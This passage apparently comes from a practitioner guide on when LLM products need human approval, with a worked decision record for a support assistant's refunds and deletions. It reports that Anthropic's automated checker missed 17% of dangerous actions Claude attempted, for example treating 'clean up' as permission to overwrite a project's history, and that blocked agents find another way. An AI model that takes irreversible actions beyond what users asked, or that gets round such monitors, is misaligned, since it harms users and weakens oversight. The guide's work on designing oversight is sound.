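
- Make rejecting as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.
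- Tell reviewers how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Explanations from the AI went with better results when people learned the outcomes and with worse results when they didn't. This is a comparison between studies, so it doesn't prove that feedback was the cause.
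- Direct attention to doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians to see AI recommendations with or without two cues. One was the AI's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. Half of the recommendations contained errors, and physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

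A traffic light could also make a reviewer less careful if it shows green for a mistake that all the models share. The team's tests should include planted errors that get a green light.

### Approving each action, or watching and stepping in

Practitioners disagree about whether a person should approve every consequential action or monitor the agent and intervene when something looks wrong. Anthropic has argued against requiring approval for every action, and since August its programming agent has used the automated checker by default on most individual and team plans. The checker blocks actions that it considers irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions individually again.

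Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This supports the checker only weakly, because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, flagged sessions are not typical, and another model graded the harm.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes, the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. When a customer asks a support assistant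 to "get rid of all this," the request is similarly ambiguous.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Its evidence is mainly against asking people to approve long streams of mostly harmless commands. That evidence doesn't show that a person who carefully reviews a few deletions, with the right records on screen, will do equally badly.

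Whether monitoring is enough depends largely on time. It can prevent permanent harm only if

time to notice + time to stop the action < time until the harm is permanent

If a deactivated account stays recoverable for 30 days, a person who checks a daily list of deactivations has plenty of time to reverse a mistake. When a deletion becomes permanent within seconds, it is better to have a person approve it first, even if that reviewer is imperfect.

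A team can combine the two by sorting actions before they reach anyone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate in which one set of rules always blocks certain actions, a second allows low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. For the assistant, the first set could block any message containing another customer's address, and the second could allow refunds within the cap and the daily budget. The person would see only deletions and unusual requests. The rules need regular checks because a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes.

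### Where the law requires a person

Some laws require human involvement however well a system performs in tests. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 14 doesn't generally require someone to approve each output, but when a system remotely identifies people by their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

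These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A shop's support assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. Closing the account of someone who earns a living by selling through the company might be significant enough for the right to apply, but refusing a $50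 refund probably isn't.

California enacted a law in September 2026 on firing decisions based on AI alone. Employers there should get legal advice before letting an AI system's score decide a dismissal.

A law that requires human review doesn't make the review effective. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, most research suggested that people couldn't reliably do the job the policies gave them. Second, the policies made faulty systems look acceptable while shifting the blame for errors onto junior staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting it.

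His evidence predates today's language models, and he wrote about governments, but his demand for evidence applies to companies too. A manager who relies on an approval gate should be able to show what share of planted errors the reviewers catch, how many requests each reviewer handles, and how much time they have for each. Reviewers also need the authority to reject a request without having to justify the delay. Without these, the company has little basis for holding the employee who clicked "approve" responsible for a wrong deletion.

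## Write the decision down and apply it to one product

After testing the assistant, timing a rollback and measuring its reviewers' performance, a team still has to reach a decision that other people can check. A one-page record for each action is enough. An auditor can then see which figures the team measured, which it guessed and which are missing.

### The decision record

| Field | What to write |
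|---|---|
| Action | One thing the system can do, with its limits |
| Worst loss per error | The most that one error can cost, and what enforces that limit |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | The 95% bound, with the number of tests and failures behind it |
| User tolerance | How many errors of this kind are acceptable, and over what period |
| Time to withdrawal | The time to notice a fault, decide and restore the old version, as measured in a drill |
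| Known adversaries | Who gains from a failure, and what limits the gain |
| Decision | One of the four outcomes below |
| Owner | The person who can stop the action and who answers for it |
| Expiry date | The day the permission ends unless the owner renews it |

If nobody renews the record before it expires, the action should require human approval again. Without an expiry date, a permission can stay in force after the people who knew why they gave it have left.

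Utah has written something similar for a riskier product. The state can agree not to enforce certain rules against a company while the company tests an AI service, and it did so with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) limits the system to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for about 190 listed drugs. The agreement runs for 12 months, requires monthly reports and lets either side end it at any time. One of its benchmarks is how well the system's decisions match physicians', but it doesn't set a pass mark.

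### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Findings that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Evals suffice | Errors are cheap and users can correct them. The failure rate is within tolerance, withdrawal is quick, and nobody gains much from a failure. |
| Evals plus staged release | The loss per error has a firm limit and the failure rate is within tolerance, but one fault could reach thousands of customers, or attackers could make small gains. |
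| Human approval before the action | Nobody can undo the harm, the loss has no known limit, or the failure rate is above tolerance. Reviewers can see enough to catch most errors, and those they miss are within tolerance. |
| Capability withheld | Errors would exceed the tolerance even with review, or an attacker could do lasting harm that a reviewer wouldn't recognise. |

If the findings point to different outcomes, the team should choose the strictest. If a law requires a person to decide, the team can't choose either of the first two outcomes, whatever the test results.

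### The support assistant's record

The test results, drill times and owners below are invented. The limits come from the calculations in earlier sections.

| Field | Answers to questions | Refunds up to $50 | Account deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss per error | $200, provided staff handle questions with more at stake | $50, with a daily budget of $30,000 for all refunds | An account and its history, valued at $5,000 |
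| Upper bound on the failure rate | 0.48% (8 errors in 3,000 tests) | 0.19% (12 errors in 10,000 tests) | 0.1% (no errors in 3,000 tests) |
| User tolerance | 2,800 wrong answers in four weeks (0.53%) | $100 a day in wrong refunds (0.2%) | One permanent wrong deletion a year |
| Time to withdrawal | About a day to notice a rise from 0.5% to 2% in a 5% canary, then 15 minutes to restore | About ten days to notice a rise from 0.2% to 2% in a 5% canary, then 15 minutes to restore | 15 minutes to restore the assistant, but erased accounts stay erased |
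| Known adversaries | People looking for another customer's data, which the assistant can't reach | Fraudsters, who get ten attempts per verified payment card | Someone who has got into another person's account |
| Decision | Evals plus staged release | Evals plus staged release | Human approval, plus a 30-day recovery period |
| Owner | Head of support | Head of payments | Data protection manager |
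| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 | 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 |

The company can afford to take ten days to notice a fault in refunds, though that is a long time. Refunds are capped, and a 5% canary receives only about 50 refund requests a day, so a rise to 2% would cost about $500 before the team noticed.

The decisions on answers and refunds hold only while the assistant passes the adversary check. It would fail that check if the company connected it to the support inbox.

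### Two checks on deletions

The 3,000 deletion tests produced no errors, but that result is compatible with up to 36.5 wrong deletions a year. The company can have a person approve each deletion, keep deleted accounts recoverable for 30 days, or do both. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong deletions and customers notice 90% within the 30 days, which is more cautious than the 95% used earlier.

| Checks in place | Calculation | Permanent wrong deletions a year |
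|---|---|---|
| None | 36,500 × 0.001 | 36.5 |
| Reviewers | 36.5 × 0.2 | 7.3 |
| Recovery period | 36.5 × 0.1 | 3.65 |
| Both, failing independently | 36.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Both, often missing the same errors | 36.5 × 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Both, with reviewers missing every error that customers miss | 36.5 × 0.1 | 3.65 |

Both checks together meet the limit of one a year if they fail independently. They may not, because some errors are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose a fifth of the wrong deletions involve customers with an old second account. Reviewers catch only 40% of these because the two accounts look alike, and customers notice only 60% because they rarely use the old one. For the other wrong deletions, reviewers catch 90% and customers notice 97.5%. The overall rates are still 80% and 90%, but the share of errors that both miss is

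0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.05

This is two and a half times the 2% expected if reviewers and customers missed errors independently, and it leaves 1.8 permanent wrong deletions a year. In the worst case, reviewers miss every error that customers miss, so approval saves no accounts beyond those the recovery period would save.

The team can't detect this overlap from the two overall rates. It should measure the reviewers' catch rate separately for each kind of error, and check how many warning emails bounce or go unopened, since those customers are unlikely to notice in time. The company could also require customers with two accounts to log in to the one they no longer want and delete it themselves. If that prevented all the errors with second accounts, the two checks would leave 0.07 permanent wrong deletions a year.

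The catch rate is also uncertain. With 80 catches in 100, the true rate could be as low as 71%, which would raise the 0.73 figure to 1.06 even if the checks were independent. The GDPR's one-month limit may force a slightly shorter recovery period for European customers.

### A meeting summariser and a system that orders medication

Suppose a company uses an LLM to summarise its internal meetings. The software sends each summary only to the people invited, who can check it against the recording and correct it. A wrong summary usually wastes a few minutes, and the company can switch the tool off in an afternoon. If 300 summaries contain no serious errors, the failure rate is probably below 1%, which is low enough for the company to rely on evals without having someone approve each summary.

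That would change if the tool could create tasks or email clients. A colleague who missed the meeting might also rely on a summary without knowing it's wrong, so the company shouldn't use summaries as the only record of important decisions.

A hospital system that orders medication is different. If it places 1,000 orders a day, 3,000 tests without an error are still compatible with up to 365 wrong orders a year, and reviewers who catch 80% of those would miss up to 73. Many of these might be harmless, but no one can reverse a fatal dose, so the hospital should not let the system place orders. Instead, physicians could choose the drug and dose, and the system could warn them about interactions with the patient's other drugs.

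Some prescribing is less dangerous. Doctronic's system may renew prescriptions but not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Utah also lets an app from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, but only for eight creams and other treatments applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A mistake with one of these is most likely to cause redness, dryness or peeling.

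Excluding controlled substances also helps against attackers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that an outside red team found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's system, but that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. That offers little reassurance about attackers, who aren't typical users, but they have less reason to attack a system that can't supply addictive drugs.

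### What reopens the decision

| Change | Field affected | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Failure rate | The 3,000 clean deletion tests came from the old model |
| New tool | Worst loss, adversaries | The assistant can read an inbox where strangers may plant instructions |
| New users | Tolerance, failure rate | Businesses join, and their accounts hold years of invoices |
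| Rise in traffic | Number of errors | Deletion requests double, which raises 0.73 permanent wrong deletions a year to 1.46 |
| Incident | Any of them | One wrong deletion in 3,000 cases raises 0.73 to about 1.2 |

A rise in traffic is the easiest of these to overlook, because it can happen without anyone making a decision or changing the assistant. The team can write a traffic limit into the record. At 137 deletion requests a day, the rate of permanent wrong deletions rises from 0.73 to one a year, so the record should lapse at that level even if the expiry date is months away.

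### Agreeing in advance which changes need fresh review

If every reworded instruction reopened the decision, urgent repairs would wait for a signature and staff would look for ways around the rule. American regulation of medical devices has a method for this. Under a predetermined change control plan, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises certain future changes to an AI device when it reviews the device itself. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

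1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the method for developing, testing and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their effects.

The guidance also sets out which kinds of change are suitable for a plan, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains.

A plan for the assistant's refunds might look like this:

1. **Changes covered.** Staff may reword the refund instructions. They may not raise the cap, add a tool or change the model.
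2. **Method.** The team draws 10,000 new refund tests and accepts at most 12 failures. It then gives the new wording to 5% of customers for ten days and withdraws it if wrong refunds rise above a stated limit.
3. **Effects.** New wording could make the assistant refuse refunds that customers are owed, or change its answers about returns, so the tests cover both.

A change that passes can go out without the owner's approval, and any change outside the plan reopens the record. The owner should approve the plan itself, because a plan approved only by its developers would lack the outside review that the FDA gives a manufacturer's plan.

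LLM products are hard to fit into such plans because so many parts can change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the parts the paper names, including the underlying model, prompts, document retrieval and guardrails. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, but stresses that the discussion paper is not official guidance.

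The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The refund team can make that trade because monitoring lets it stop a run of wrong refunds while the loss is still small. For deletions, the trade works only if someone finds the mistake before the company erases the account.

The list of permitted changes should be short. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports a warning from Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, about "scope creep". Once a customer has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than the tool faced at first. A broad change control plan would make such changes easier.

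### When review can be relaxed

Each deletion that a person reviews is also a test on a real request. After enough of them, the team may be able to review only a sample. Factories have long had a rule for this. Hryniewicz describes the original version, which Harold Dodge published in 1943:

1. Inspect every item until *i* in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of the items. After the first defect, go back to inspecting all of them.

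*MIL-STD-1916*, an American military standard, also requires a return to full inspection if production stops for more than three operating days, the items' configuration changes, or the process becomes unstable. A new model or a rewritten deletion instruction changes the assistant's configuration, so either should bring back full review of deletions, even if the plan allows the change.

The team can work out *i* from its limit of one permanent wrong deletion a year. If the recovery period saves 90% of accounts, the assistant working without review could make ten wrong deletions a year, or one in 3,650 requests. The team then needs 3 × 3,650 = 10,950 requests without an error, by the rule of three. Reviewers catch only 80% of errors, so the number rises to about 13,700, which takes 137 days. Without the recovery period, the team would need ten times as many requests, which would take almost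 four years.

An assistant that makes one wrong deletion a year has a 74% chance of getting through those 137 days without a recorded error. At 36.5 wrong deletions a year, the chance is about 1 in 57,000. But a team that restarts the count after every error will eventually get a clean run by luck, even if its assistant is slightly too unreliable. After a second restart, the team should look for a cause before counting again.

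Suppose the team then reviews a random 10% of deletions, and a fault raises the error rate to 1%, or one wrong deletion a day. Reviewers would take 12.5 days on average to catch one (1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8)). The affected accounts would still be recoverable, so the team could restore full review and recheck everything the assistant had deactivated in the past 30 days. Rechecking could take 200 hours, at four minutes for each of 3,000 accounts. There is also an 8% chance that reviewers would catch no wrong deletions for 30 days, so full review should also start if a customer restores an account they never asked to delete.

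The reviewers need checking as well. ASTM (2011), a standard for this kind of sampling, defines a "checking inspection", in which the supplier reinspects a sample of items after full inspection to find out how well the inspectors did. For deletions, planted errors show how well the reviewers catch mistakes.

### How Utah relaxes review

Utah's prescription pilots use a similar sequence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the rules for Legion, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives the conditions for Nolla to move to the next stage.

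| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterwards | Final stage | Condition for relaxing review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No pass mark given for agreement with physicians |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

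A hard stop is a condition that must send the patient to a physician. Counting missed hard stops separately is sensible because agreement on routine cases could hide a few dangerous mistakes. But if only ten of the first 100 patients had a hard stop and the app caught all ten, its true miss rate for hard stops could still be as high as 26%.

Passing the other thresholds also proves less than it seems to. Legion can pass with four disagreements in 250 requests, but the true disagreement rate could then be as high as 3.6%. With nine disagreements in the next 1,000 requests, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. Whether those rates are safe depends on what the disagreements were about.

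Doctronic's early results show why. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's renewal recommendations in the first five months. In the other 9%, they asked for more information, but a second physician usually thought this unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. A 98% pass mark could therefore fail a good system because physicians disagree with each other. A high agreement rate could also mean that physicians approve too readily. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though Utah has started an independent review.

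Seven months into the programme, physicians were still approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare says 10% of cases will be checked in the next phase, but the agreement requires physicians to check all of the next 1,000 patients. Utah can amend the plan only in writing, so an auditor can find out which rule applies.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects to relaxing review at all. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The objection is strong when a patient may have taken the wrong drug before anyone reviews the case. It is weaker for the assistant's deletions during the recovery period, because a reviewer who finds a mistake two weeks later can still restore the account.

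The decision to relax review also needs to come from someone who doesn't benefit from it. Two of Utah's newer pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, and a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees Nolla's reviews. At the support company, the data protection manager should make this decision for deletions, because the support department would save almost seven hours of work a day by ending full review.
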